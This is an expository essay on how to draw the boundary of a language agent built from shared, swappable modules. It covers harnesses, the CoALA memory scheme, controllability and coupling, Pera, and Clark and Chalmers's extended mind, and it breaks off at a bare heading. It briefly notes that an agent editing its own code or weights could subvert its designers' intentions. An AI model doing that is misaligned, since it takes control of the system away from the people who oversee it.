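# Where an AI agent begins and ends when its modules are shared and reconfigurable

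## What is a language agent, and what would a boundary around it separate?

A language agent is a software system that uses a language model to choose actions, then carries them out. It may open files, run programs, search the web or send messages, and it uses the results to help choose its next action. Developers build these systems from parts, many of which serve more than one agent. Thousands of agents may call the same model, and several may write to the same notes. An operator can also replace almost any part while the others keep running. This makes it hard to say where one agent ends and something else begins.

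### The model and the harness

The language model does the choosing. It is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. In symbols, it has learned a distribution P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability of the i-th token given all the tokens before it. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the passage and repeats, so "I went to the" may continue with "market" on one run and "beach" on the next. Training sets the model's weights, a long list of numbers that ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model.

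*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning they keep no information from one call to the next. If a user tells a chatbot her name and asks for it a minute later, she gets the right answer only because the program around the model sends her first message again along with the second. On each call, the model works only from its weights and the text it is given, which is called the context.

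A model alone can only turn text into more text. The program around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, reads its output, runs tools and repeats the process. A tool here is any software that the harness can run when the model's output specifies it, such as a command line or a web search. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a page from Florida Atlantic University, summarizes this arrangement as "agent = model + harness", where the harness determines whether the actions chosen by the model are carried out.

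Both are modules, parts of an agent with their own function and interface. A memory store, a tool and a prompt (the instructions a developer or user writes for the model) are also modules. Researchers sort an agent's memories and actions into several kinds, but the loop that joins the modules looks much the same in each case.

### One cycle of the loop

Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, is a convenient example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its harness in detail. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness first assembles a context containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory, and, at the end, the user's request. It then sends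 this context to the model.

The model returns a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command, so the harness runs it on the user's machine. This is the action, and the printed text is the new observation. The harness appends the request and the printed text to the earlier context, which is otherwise unchanged, and sends the whole thing back to the model. The model can then produce another request based on the README, perhaps to edit the file. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model outputs only a message to the user, with no tool request. The loop then stops until the user writes again.

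The continuity of the work therefore lies outside the model, in the harness, which resends the history with each request. OpenAI's servers also let a client refer back to an earlier response instead of resending everything, but Codex does not use this option, mainly to keep each request stateless and to accommodate customers who do not want their data stored.

The history can also be replaced. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and a long session will exceed it. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the accumulated items with a shorter list that represents them and continues from there. A user can also switch models or change the working directory mid-conversation. Outside servers can supply extra tools and change which ones they offer during a session, and Codex's own restrictions on file and network access do not apply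 to those tools.

An instance is one running use of a model, with its own context, tools and history. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare instances to the running copies of a program that an operating system tracks by number. They add that instances are not necessarily separated in hardware, since a provider may process calls from different instances together on one machine. An instance can also start other instances, called subagents, to do parts of its task. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that the developer of the model Kimi K2.5 advertises swarms of up to 100 subagents.

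### The agent and its environment

The exchange of actions and observations is much older than language models. It is the standard picture in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that receives an observation and a reward and then emits an action, to which the environment responds with the next observation and reward. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, quoted in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), defines an agent more broadly as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators.

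*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the picture exact, leaving rewards aside. It starts with an interface, a pair of sets (A, O), where A holds the possible actions (at least two) and O the possible observations (at least one). A history is a sequence of action-observation pairs, and H is the set of all histories. The other two definitions follow:

- An environment is a function e: H × A → Δ(O). Given the history so far and the latest action, it yields a probability distribution over the next observation.
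- An agent is a function λ: H → Δ(A). Given the history so far, it yields a probability distribution over the next action.

In the README example the actions are commands and the observations are whatever the commands print.

Both functions refer to the interface, so someone must decide which signals pass between the agent and the rest of the world before either definition can apply. For Codex, the definitions fit at least two boundaries. If the boundary encloses the whole program, the actions are commands and the observations are their results. If it encloses only the model, the actions are strings of output text, the observations are the contexts that the harness sends, and the harness is part of the environment, along with the user's files.

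These definitions also leave open which side is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), which uses nearly the same definitions, points out that swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The mathematics describes two systems that exchange signals, and the person using it decides which one to call the agent.

Some writers have objected to how much this takes for granted. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) lists the clear distinction between agent and environment as the first strong assumption of the standard model, and adds that the boundary drawn around the agent also determines which kinds of interaction are possible. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) considers a simple program written as one long series of instructions, where it is unclear which lines are the agent and which are the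 environment. It argues that people draw conceptual boundaries around parts that are relatively connected and stable because this helps them describe what is going on.

The assumption is harmless for many purposes. The programmer of a chess engine can tell the engine from the board, and no other engine shares its parts. Language agents are often harder to separate from their environment and from one another.

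### Two assistants

Suppose a software company owns and runs two language agents. Assistant 1 sorts incoming bug reports, and assistant 2 writes fixes. Both call the same hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers, and both read from and write to one notes store. Either can start a reviewer, a subagent that checks a piece of work and reports back. Each assistant has its own context and permissions. For example, assistant 1 can label and rank reports, while assistant 2 can change code.

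A customer reports that the program crashes when she exports a file. Assistant 1 marks the report as urgent and leaves a note that the fault lies in the code that handles dates. An hour later, assistant 2's harness loads this note into the model's context, and the model generates a proposed change to the date code. Assistant 2 starts a reviewer, which approves the change. But the fault is elsewhere, and the change breaks the company's calendar.

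The same model produced both the note and the faulty fix, called with different contexts, and the note reached assistant 2 through a store that neither assistant controls alone. This makes it hard to say which agent made the mistake. Asking where the agent's boundary is in this case could mean any of three things.

**What is inside the agent, and what is environment?** The environment is everything that a given description places outside the agent and that exchanges observations and actions with it. The agent boundary determines whether each part of a system belongs to the agent, its environment or another agent. Assistant 2's notes store could count as part of the assistant's memory or as something in the environment that the assistant consults. Writers use "agent" inconsistently even in simpler cases. Bolin often uses it for the harness alone, while FAU uses it for the harness and the model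 together. Chan and colleagues include the model, its memory and its supporting code, and place tools and other agents in the environment.

Two properties of a module affect the choice. Controllability is the degree to which only the agent can change the module. A scratch file that only assistant 2 can edit has higher controllability than the shared notes. Coupling is the degree to which modules are designed for and depend on one another. A prompt that works with only one model is tightly coupled to that model, while a general web search tool usually has very little coupling to other modules.

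**How many agents are there at one time?** Individuation means deciding what counts as one agent and how many there are. The company's staff would probably say that they have two assistants, or three agents while a reviewer is running. Someone at the model's provider might see one model answering a stream of requests. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the household is now dealing with one agent or eighteen. The essay *The Pando Problem* compares such cases to Pando, an aspen grove in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trunks on a single root system. One reason to count each trunk as a tree is that the others stay standing when one is cut down, but the shared roots are a reason to count the grove as one organism. There may also be agents at more than one level. In *Hierarchical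 Agency*, an edited conversation with the language model Claude, Jan starts from the observation that agents often consist of other agents, as corporations consist of departments. If so, we could count two assistants and also count one larger system.

**Does the agent stay the same over time?** An agent persists if it remains the same agent while its parts change. Suppose the provider retires the hosted model and the company connects assistant 2 to a successor but keeps the assistant's prompt, permissions and notes. Or suppose the model stays the same but someone wipes the notes. Arbel and colleagues compare an agent whose parts are gradually replaced to the Ship of Theseus, the ship in the old puzzle whose crew replaces every plank. They add that appealing to psychological continuity does not settle how much an agent can change and still be the same agent.

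Whether the same agent remains after a change depends on what counts as the agent. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) considers a view that identifies an AI with a particular version of a model, so that switching to a successor brings in a different AI. It also considers a view that identifies an AI with a conversation, which continues as long as the system inherits the earlier context and keeps producing a coherent exchange. According to the essay, even good evidence that Claude has a stable and recognisable character would not settle the choice between such views.

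Answering one of the three questions does not answer the other two. Someone could decide that the notes store lies outside both assistants and still not know whether the assistants, which share one model, are one agent or two. Even if they are two agents this morning, assistant 2 may or may not be the same agent after tonight's upgrade. But the answers do constrain one another. If the hosted model is part of each assistant, then either two agents can share a part or there is only one agent.

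The company has practical reasons to care where the boundary lies. Some safety schemes set AI systems against each other as players in a game, and *The Pando Problem* warns that game theory's predictions depend heavily on who the players are. If the reviewer tends to err wherever assistant 2 errs, its approval is much weaker evidence than an independent opinion. The boundary also matters for correction, because the false note would remain in the store for the next instance to read even if the company restarted assistant 2 or moved it to another model. It matters for accountability too. Arbel and colleagues argue that penalizing the wrong AI will not deter the one that did the harm, and that even finding the responsible human begins with establishing which AI acted.

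## How do cognitive architectures divide an agent into modules?

Decades before language models existed, AI researchers were dividing agents into memories, actions and a control loop, a design they called a cognitive architecture. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) defines a cognitive architecture as the task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge to produce behavior. The same infrastructure can therefore control a robot or a computer game character, depending on the knowledge a programmer adds. Soar, which Laird helped create, dates from the early 1980s and supplied much of the vocabulary that writers now use for language agents.

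### Rules and memories in Soar

Soar grew out of production systems. A production is a rule with a precondition and an action. In the 1940s the logician Emil Post used such rules to rewrite strings of symbols, so that XYZ → XWZ permits replacing Y with W wherever Y stands between X and Z. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later used productions to describe behavior. Their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* includes a thermostat with four rules, which Sumers and colleagues reproduce:

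- If the temperature is above 70° and below 72°, stop.
- If it is below 32°, call for repairs and turn on the electric heater.
- If it is below 70° and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace.
- If it is above 72° and the furnace is on, turn off the furnace.

At 30° with the furnace off, the second and third rules both apply, so the system also needs control flow, a procedure for choosing among rules that apply. The simplest kind ranks the rules and uses the highest-ranked one that applies.

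Soar has a more elaborate control flow that works on several memories. Working memory holds the current situation, including perceptual input, goals and intermediate results. Soar also has three long-term memories: procedural memory for rules, semantic memory for facts, and episodic memory for past experiences. Laird illustrates them with the task of imagining the word "WOW", turning it upside down, and saying when you last saw the sister of the person it then names. A Soar agent built for the task rotates an image of the word and recognizes "MOM". It then looks up the mother's sister in semantic memory and searches episodic memory for the last time it saw her. Rules in procedural memory start each of these steps.

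The agent works in a repeating decision cycle. New input enters working memory, and rules fire in parallel to propose operators (possible internal or external actions) and create preferences among them. A fixed procedure then selects one operator, further rules apply it, and any commands go to the motor system. In an example from the Soar manual, three blocks start on a table and must be stacked into a tower. The rules propose six moves, since each block could go on top of either of the other two. None of the six is preferred over the others, so the program picks one at random and updates working memory with the block's new position.

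Soar reaches an impasse when its rules propose no operator, do not determine which proposed operator to choose, or do not specify how to apply the chosen one. It then opens a substate and uses the same cycle to look for the missing knowledge, for example by simulating each move. Soar can also turn what it finds into a new rule, so an agent can extend its own procedural memory.

These architectures lost popularity in AI, according to Sumers and colleagues, because they needed many handwritten rules and worked only in domains that logical predicates could describe. Language models ease both problems because they accept arbitrary text and are trained rather than programmed with handwritten rules. Sumers and colleagues describe a language model as a probabilistic production system that assigns a probability P(Y | X) to each production X → XY, which extends the string X with Y. Language models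 are less legible, however, because a person can read the thermostat's four rules but not billions of weights.

*CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system that combines Soar with a language model and leaves Soar in control. When Soar's rules run out, the system sends the impasse to the language model for advice and stores the answer as a new rule. Sumers and colleagues' framework, Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), instead puts the language model at the center and adds memories and a decision cycle modeled on Soar's.

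### CoALA's four memories

CoALA describes an agent by its memories, its possible actions and its procedure for choosing an action. The memories have the same names as Soar's.

**Working memory** holds whatever the agent needs for the current decision, such as recent observations, active goals and the results of reasoning. It is a data structure that lasts from one model call to the next, and the harness builds the context for each call from part of it. The harness then parses the model's output and stores the result in working memory, for example as a tool name and its arguments.

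**Episodic memory** stores experience from earlier decision cycles, such as a log of events or the record of a previous attempt at a game.

**Semantic memory** stores knowledge about the world and about the agent itself. It may be read-only, such as a game manual, or the agent may add its own conclusions to it. One system described by Sumers and colleagues reviews its failed attempts and saves lessons, such as that a kitchen has no dishwasher.

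**Procedural memory** stores knowledge of how to do things. In a language agent, this knowledge is implicit in the model's weights and explicit in the agent's code, which includes the prompt templates, the procedures for carrying out actions and the decision procedure. CoALA therefore classes both the model and most of the harness as procedural memory, although engineers usually treat them as the two main parts of an agent.

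Episodic and semantic memory can begin empty, but a designer has to supply procedural memory with some working code before the agent can do anything. The agent could later change its procedural memory by editing this code or by fine-tuning (further training) the model. Sumers and colleagues consider this much riskier than writing to the other memories, because it can introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions.

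### Actions and the decision cycle

CoALA sorts actions by what they read and write. Three kinds are internal, and the fourth, grounding, connects the agent to the outside world.

| Action | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Long-term memory | Working memory |
| Reasoning | Working memory | Working memory, by calling the language model |
| Learning | Working memory | Long-term memory |
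| Grounding | Working memory | The environment, whose response returns to working memory |

Grounding covers physical action, conversation with people or other agents, and the use of digital systems such as websites. Learning has a broader meaning here than in most writing about AI and includes saving even a single sentence to a notes file.

Each decision cycle has a planning stage and an execution stage. Planning uses reasoning and retrieval to choose a learning or grounding action, in up to three steps:

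1. **Proposal.** The agent generates one or more candidate actions, usually by sampling them from the model. If there are only a few possible actions, it can simply list them all.
2. **Evaluation.** It assigns each candidate a value. The value might come from a handwritten rule, from the probability that the model gives the candidate, from a separately trained scoring function, or from the model's reasoning about what would happen next.
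3. **Selection.** It picks a candidate, for example the one with the highest value or the one that wins a majority vote. It can also reject them all and return to proposal.

Execution then runs the code for the selected action, the agent observes the result, and the cycle repeats.

Many of the agents that Sumers and colleagues survey skip some of these steps. SayCan, a kitchen robot from 2022, has a fixed list of 551 skills, such as finding an apple or going to the table, so it needs no separate proposal step. It scores each skill by combining the language model's estimate with a learned value. ReAct, from the same year, reasons once about the situation, generates one action and executes it without comparing alternatives. It also has no long-term memory that it can write to.

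Two agents from 2023 use all four kinds of action. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft and writes its skills as small programs, which can call one another. For example, a program for fighting zombies can call one that makes a stone sword. The model reasons about the game's feedback to check whether a new program worked. If the program passes this check, Voyager saves it in a library, which is a write to procedural memory. The characters in Generative Agents live in a simulated town. Each keeps a list of events in episodic memory and retrieves entries according to how recent, important and relevant they are. It draws conclusions from these entries, such as that it now likes to ski, then stores the conclusions in semantic memory and uses them to plan its day.

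### The retail assistant and the two bug-fixers

Sumers and colleagues also show how to design an agent with the scheme, using the example of a shopping assistant that helps customers find products. The assistant needs semantic memory for the items on sale, episodic memory for each customer's purchases and conversations, procedural memory for the functions that query this data, and working memory for the state of the dialogue.

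The designer then sets the agent's access to each store. The shopping assistant can read and write episodic memory, because it should remember its customers. It can read semantic and procedural memory but not write to them, because it should not change the inventory or its own code. Finally, the designer chooses a decision procedure. The assistant might retrieve a customer's history to guess what she wants, assess whether search results fit, and save a summary of the conversation after it ends.

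The company with two assistants, one sorting bug reports and one writing fixes, can describe its system in the same way. Suppose neither assistant can edit its own harness.

| Memory | Shopping assistant | Assistants 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Working | State of the dialogue | Each assistant's current task and history |
| Episodic | Customer histories (read and write) | Notes about events, such as a crash during an export (shared, read and write) |
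| Semantic | Items for sale (read only) | Notes stating facts, such as where a fault lies (shared, read and write) |
| Procedural | Query functions (read only) | The hosted model's weights (shared) and each assistant's harness code (both read only) |

This makes the mistake easier to trace. Assistant 1 reasoned to a false conclusion about the date code and wrote it to the notes, a learning action. Assistant 2 retrieved the note, reasoned from it and changed the company's program, a grounding action. If the company had copied the shopping assistant's permissions, assistant 1 could have recorded the crash but not its guess about the cause. But enforcing this would require two separate stores, because a single write permission on one notes file can't allow events and block conclusions.

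The scheme is less clear about the reviewer. The reviewer's approval could be the evaluation step in assistant 2's own cycle, or starting the reviewer could be a grounding action that opens a conversation with another agent. Sumers and colleagues propose using controllability and coupling to settle such cases. The tables also list only what each agent is allowed to do to a memory, not who else can change it. Even the shopping assistant's inventory must change from time to time, so somebody other than the assistant has write access to its semantic memory.

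### The case for standard modules, and a model that would not need them

Sumers and colleagues say their most important advice may be to build agents from structured modules. They point to robotics, where many different machines run the same standard software. Researchers who agree on terms can compare their agents and reuse one another's parts. A company can maintain one library of components and test each component once, instead of having every team build its own agent. Customers would then use versions of the same base agent throughout the company.

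"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" recommends using ordinary code sparingly because, although it is easy to inspect, it tends to fail in situations its designer did not foresee. A language model handles unfamiliar situations better but is harder to interpret. So code should mostly supply general methods that make up for the model's weaknesses, such as a search through alternative plans.

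There is also a scientific reason to keep the parts distinct. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, points out that a model connected to a calculator will probably do better at arithmetic than the model alone. Someone who reports only that language models can do arithmetic leaves out whether the model had a calculator.

In *Enabling Novel Mission Operations and Interactions with ROSA*, Royce, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) describe an agent from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that lets people operate robots in plain language. They tried it on two physical robots and a simulated one, and they say it follows CoALA because it has an action space, memory modules, decision logic and a language model. This is a loose fit, since almost any language agent has these four things. ROSA's memory consists of the chat history and a scratchpad for plans, which is only a labeled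 section of the context. Royce and colleagues found this too limited for long-running plans and intend to add CoALA's episodic and semantic memories.

Better models might make some of this structure unnecessary. Sumers and colleagues imagined a future model, GPT-N, that carries out the whole decision cycle in its context by listing every possible action, simulating and evaluating each one, and keeping its entire long-term memory in a very long text. GPT-N+1 would do all this inside the network, with no intermediate text. They thought both were unlikely in the immediate future, but expected that longer contexts could make separate memories less important. They also suggested that CoALA could still guide researchers looking for the circuits that perform each function.

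GPT-N's memories are still text, so an operator could read them, delete a false note or copy some of them to another agent. In GPT-N+1, memory and planning would still occur, but not in separate parts, so an operator would have no interface for restricting, sharing or replacing either one. Whether an agent has modules in the practical sense therefore depends on how its builders implement these functions.

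### Harnesses in 2026

Current harnesses have partly moved in GPT-N's direction. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a control loop that Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenClaw all broadly follow. After setting up the general instructions and tools, the harness builds the context and calls the model. If the output is a final answer, the harness delivers it. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, collects the result and checks whether the context has grown too long before repeating the loop.

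This loop has CoALA's proposal and execution steps but lacks its evaluation and selection steps. If the agent weighs alternatives, it does so in the text the model generates before choosing a tool call. Explicit planning has become optional. *Beyond the Model* (2026) treats it as one of five mechanisms to add one at a time to a minimal harness for software engineering, along with a tool registry, context compression, subagents and skills that load only when needed. *JIT-Agent* (2026) allows a harness whose planner returns an empty instruction.

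Other functions have moved out of the model. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) groups them into memory, skills, protocols and the harness that coordinates them. CoALA can describe most of these functions, though some fit awkwardly.

**Skills** are reusable routines, which may include written instructions, templates and programs. In CoALA's terms, they are explicit procedural memory. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) notes that one catalogue of agent designs lists Voyager's skill library as an example of a registry. Voyager wrote its own skills, but people can also supply them to an agent. In *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026), expert knowledge enters the agent through skills.

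**Compaction** shortens the history when the context is nearly full. ROSA drops old messages. The harness in *Beyond the Model* trims messages and condenses observations while keeping recent results and other valuable output, and it saves logs so that people can check what it removed. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent writes a file containing its goal, the paths it has explored, signs of failure and its next actions. Later agents can read this file and continue the work, so a method for managing one agent's working memory also produces a shared long-term memory.

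CoALA has no module for subagents. According to *RocketSmith* (2026), the parent receives only a summary of a subagent's final response. The parent's harness could treat this exchange as a conversation with another agent, which CoALA classes as grounding. But the exchange also resembles reasoning, because the parent sends text and gets text back, much as it does when it calls its own model.

**Protocols** fix the form of the messages an agent exchanges with its tools or other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, lets an outside server offer tools to many different harnesses. A protocol makes the tools interchangeable, but as *Externalization in LLM Agents* observes, it does not determine when an agent should use them.

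Sumers and colleagues' hope for interchangeable parts has therefore largely come true, and *JIT-Agent* takes it furthest. It keeps the model fixed and assembles a new harness for each task by choosing one version each of a memory module M, a planning module P, an action module A and a module F that organizes tools and skills. Five compatible versions of each module would give 5⁴ = 625 possible harnesses for the same model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* makes the control logic easy to swap by writing it in a plain-English document that a shared program interprets. Someone could then change an agent's decision procedure by editing that document.

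The hope for standard terms has been less fully met. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* reports a common division into perception, planning, memory and tool use, which differs from CoALA's scheme and from the groupings in *JIT-Agent* and *Externalization in LLM Agents*. Memory is the only heading that all four share. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness as everything except the model, including the file system and browser, which CoALA would often treat as digital environments. These schemes mostly describe the same machinery, but each would give a different count of an agent's modules.

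### An architecture for agents that keep running

CoALA's decision cycle also covers little of what happens between tasks. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia et al., 2026) extends it to agents that serve the same person or organization for a long time. The paper's framework, Pera, keeps reasoning, retrieval and grounding, and broadens learning into "updating", which covers any change to the agent's internal state or implementation. It also adds three actions. Sensing monitors the environment and the agent itself for changes. Dispatching sends a task for execution and sets when it starts. Instantiation creates a running agent for the task.

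Instantiation depends on a distinction that CoALA leaves implicit. Pera separates the agent specification (the model's weights and the agent's code) from the task runtime (one execution of that specification). In the software company, the name "assistant 2" could refer to the specification, which would stay in place from day to day, or to a runtime, which would be new for each bug.

Pera also sorts stored information by how long it should last. Transient context serves one task, episodic context holds experience from past tasks, and persistent context holds whatever matters to the continuing service. These categories replace CoALA's distinction between events and facts, so the note about the date code would fall into a different category in each scheme.

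The larger change is that the agent maintains its own modules. Dou and colleagues give the example of an agent that submits expense reports through a website and fails repeatedly after the website changes. Pera would create a maintenance task to inspect the new pages and revise the stored procedure, while keeping the old version in case the revision fails. The task is complete once a test report goes through. Before the new procedure replaces the old one, a further review runs it on the kinds of report that worked before.

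In 2023, Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that learned new procedures for learning or decision-making. Dou and colleagues cite several systems that rewrite their own source code, and under Pera, an agent could also revise its sensing and maintenance components. But Pera, like CoALA, is a conceptual framework. Its main case study, in which an agent looks after the computers used to train a series of models, illustrates the design and does not test whether such an agent would revise itself safely.

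Dou and colleagues also propose training a model on useful improvements to its harness, so that they become part of the weights. They describe early work that fine-tunes models on records of agents' behavior, but say the link between improving a harness and training a model has been little explored. The training they propose would bring a small part of GPT-N+1 into existing systems. Suppose assistant 2 had a skill file for checking date code, and the provider trained the shared model to follow the same routine. Deleting the file would no longer remove the routine from assistant 2, and assistant 1 would now have it too.

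## When does a module count as inside the agent?

A cognitive architecture describes what each module does, but a module can often do the same job inside or outside the agent. Assistant 2's harness would load the same note into the context whether it came from a private file or from a store that half the company can edit. Sumers and colleagues suggest deciding whether a module is inside the agent by who can change it (controllability) and how much modules depend on one another (coupling).

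### CoALA's three boundary cases

A robot's body separates it fairly clearly from the room it works in, but a program has no physical boundary. Sumers and colleagues discuss three cases where this makes it unclear what is part of the agent.

Sumers and colleagues class the live Wikipedia site as an external environment for an agent that looks up facts there, because other users can change an article between lookups. They class an offline copy as internal memory if only the agent can write to it, even though the site and the copy might contain the same text when the agent reads them.

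An agent may also write a program, run it, and use the results to improve it before giving an answer. If the program runs in the agent's own virtual environment, Sumers and colleagues count this as reasoning, an internal action. If it runs on an external machine, which may have security vulnerabilities, they count it as grounding.

Their last case is an agent that uses one prompt to propose actions and another to evaluate them. This could be one agent or two. They recommend treating the prompts as parts of one agent if the developer designed them for each other and neither works well alone. If each is useful by itself, it may be better to speak of two agents. For example, an evaluator prompt that works only with this proposer's output format belongs to the same agent as the proposer, while a general prompt for reviewing code could work with other proposers.

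Sumers and colleagues use controllability to decide what is inside an agent and coupling to decide how many agents there are. But coupling also helps decide what is inside, because a module that an agent can't work without is an obvious candidate for being part of it. They give no rule for modules on which the two tests give different answers. They regard these dilemmas as mainly conceptual and let practitioners choose whichever framing they prefer, as long as it is consistent and useful for their work.

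If the framing must be consistent, a developer can't call the notes store "the assistant's memory" when it helps and "the environment" when a false note leads to a bad fix.

Controllability is also harder to apply than the Wikipedia case suggests. It requires that the agent can change the module and that nobody else can. The shopping assistant's inventory, which only the shop's staff can update, fails both conditions. By this test it is part of the environment, although Sumers and colleagues list it as semantic memory. They also count a model's weights as procedural memory, and few agents can change their own weights. A system administrator can edit almost any file an agent uses, so hardly anything is controllable in the strict sense. It makes more sense to ask how likely someone else is to change a module while the agent is relying on it.

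### Where controllability and coupling disagree

The two properties can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the agent can change it** | A private plan that the agent rereads and revises at each step | A private log that the harness writes and never reads |
| **Others can change it** | A hosted model, for an agent whose prompts were tuned to it | Live Wikipedia, used for an occasional lookup |

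By both tests, the private plan is inside the agent and live Wikipedia is outside it.

The hosted model is harder to place. Assistant 2 can't choose actions without it, and its developer may have spent weeks adjusting the prompts to suit the model's responses. But the provider can retrain or retire the model without asking the company. If we go by controllability and put the model in the environment, the assistant consists of a harness and some text, with nothing that selects actions. This description is coherent, but coupling seems the better guide here because the description leaves out most of what people want to explain when they ask why the assistant did something.

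Even so, the dependence is mostly one-way. The company wrote its prompts for the model, but the provider did not build the model for assistant 2, and the model would work just as well if the company closed. By contrast, Sumers and colleagues' proposer and evaluator depend on each other. If their test also required mutual dependence, it would not count the hosted model as tightly coupled to the assistant.

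The private log has the opposite problem. Suppose assistant 2's harness appends a line to a file after each action, no other program can write to the file, and no later step reads it. The assistant has complete control of the log, yet deleting it would make no difference to what the assistant did. The log records the agent's past but doesn't function as its memory. If a developer added a step that searched the log before each fix, the same lines would begin to influence the assistant's actions.

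Controllability and coupling therefore measure different things. A highly controllable module will probably still be as the agent left it, while removing a tightly coupled one would greatly change the agent's behavior. There is no obvious way to weigh one property against the other, so anyone who wants a single boundary has to decide which matters more.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) raised a similar problem about people. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which a player must decide whether a falling shape will fit into a slot. According to measurements they cite from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, mentally rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while using a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether the shape fits.

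Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Using the implant seems to be a form of thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull. Their general claim, now known as the parity principle, is that if part of the world functions as a process we would readily call cognitive in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

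Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the story of Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. They argue that Otto did too, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

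"The Extended Mind" argues partly that we can explain Otto's actions more simply if we say he already has a belief about the address before he looks it up. If we said he believes only that the address is in his notebook, and then reads it, we would have to add this step to the explanation of nearly everything he does, because he uses the notebook all the time. We don't explain Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory.

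Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he reads there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth feature, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, is necessary for belief, since people may acquire beliefs subliminally. The fewer of these features hold, the less clear it is that the person has the belief, and in some cases there may be no definite answer.

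Clark and Chalmers do not list exclusive control among their criteria. They consider the objection that someone could take Otto's notebook away, and reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, yet this possibility does not deprive her of her beliefs. Sumers and colleagues, by contrast, treat the chance that other users will edit Wikipedia as enough to put it outside the agent. Clark and Chalmers don't say whether Otto would believe a false entry that someone had slipped into his notebook. They also allow that one person's beliefs could be held partly in another person, such as a spouse or a familiar waiter, given enough trust, reliance and access.

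### The objection that coupling is not enough

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa criticize what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to conclude that an object is part of an agent's thinking because it is connected to the agent in some way. They open their criticism with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Connection doesn't generally make one thing part of another. The neurons that lead into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle.

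Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a cognitive process depends on what kind of thing it is. They propose two marks of cognition. The first is non-derived content, meaning content that does not depend on a social convention. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, but nobody had to agree on what a thought about dogs would mean. The second is particular kinds of causal process, such as those that psychologists describe with laws of memory formation and recall. They argue that, on the available evidence, these processes occur in brains and do not extend into tools. They add that tools work in so many different ways that a single science of brains and tools together is unlikely. In their view, cognition only happens to be confined to brains, and later evidence could show that it isn't. They also admit that psychology has no well-established theory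 of what makes a process cognitive.

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies to Adams and Aizawa that the two sides have largely misunderstood each other. He points out that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think, but it is still part of a monkey that does. The conditions on Otto's notebook were meant to settle whether the notebook belongs to a larger cognitive system, and they don't imply that it could think by itself. Clark adds that even if only certain kinds of object could be parts of a mind, we would still need some form of coupling to tell which mind a part belonged to.

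He answers the argument about content by imagining Martians who can store images of printed pages in their brains and read them later. We would surely count these images as part of the Martians' memory, although the words in them get their meaning by convention. Even if every mind needs some non-derived content, it doesn't follow that every part of a mind must have it. Adams and Aizawa later defended their position again in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition* (2010), and Piredda defended the extended mind in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017).

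Adams and Aizawa are right that dependence alone proves very little. Assistant 2 depends completely on the electricity supply to the provider's data center, and nobody would call the power station part of the assistant. But the conditions on Otto's notebook require more than dependence, and the power station fails them because it supplies no information for the assistant to retrieve and accept. The neurons are not part of the muscle, but both are parts of the same animal, which is closer to what Clark claimed about Otto and his notebook.

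### The notes store by each test

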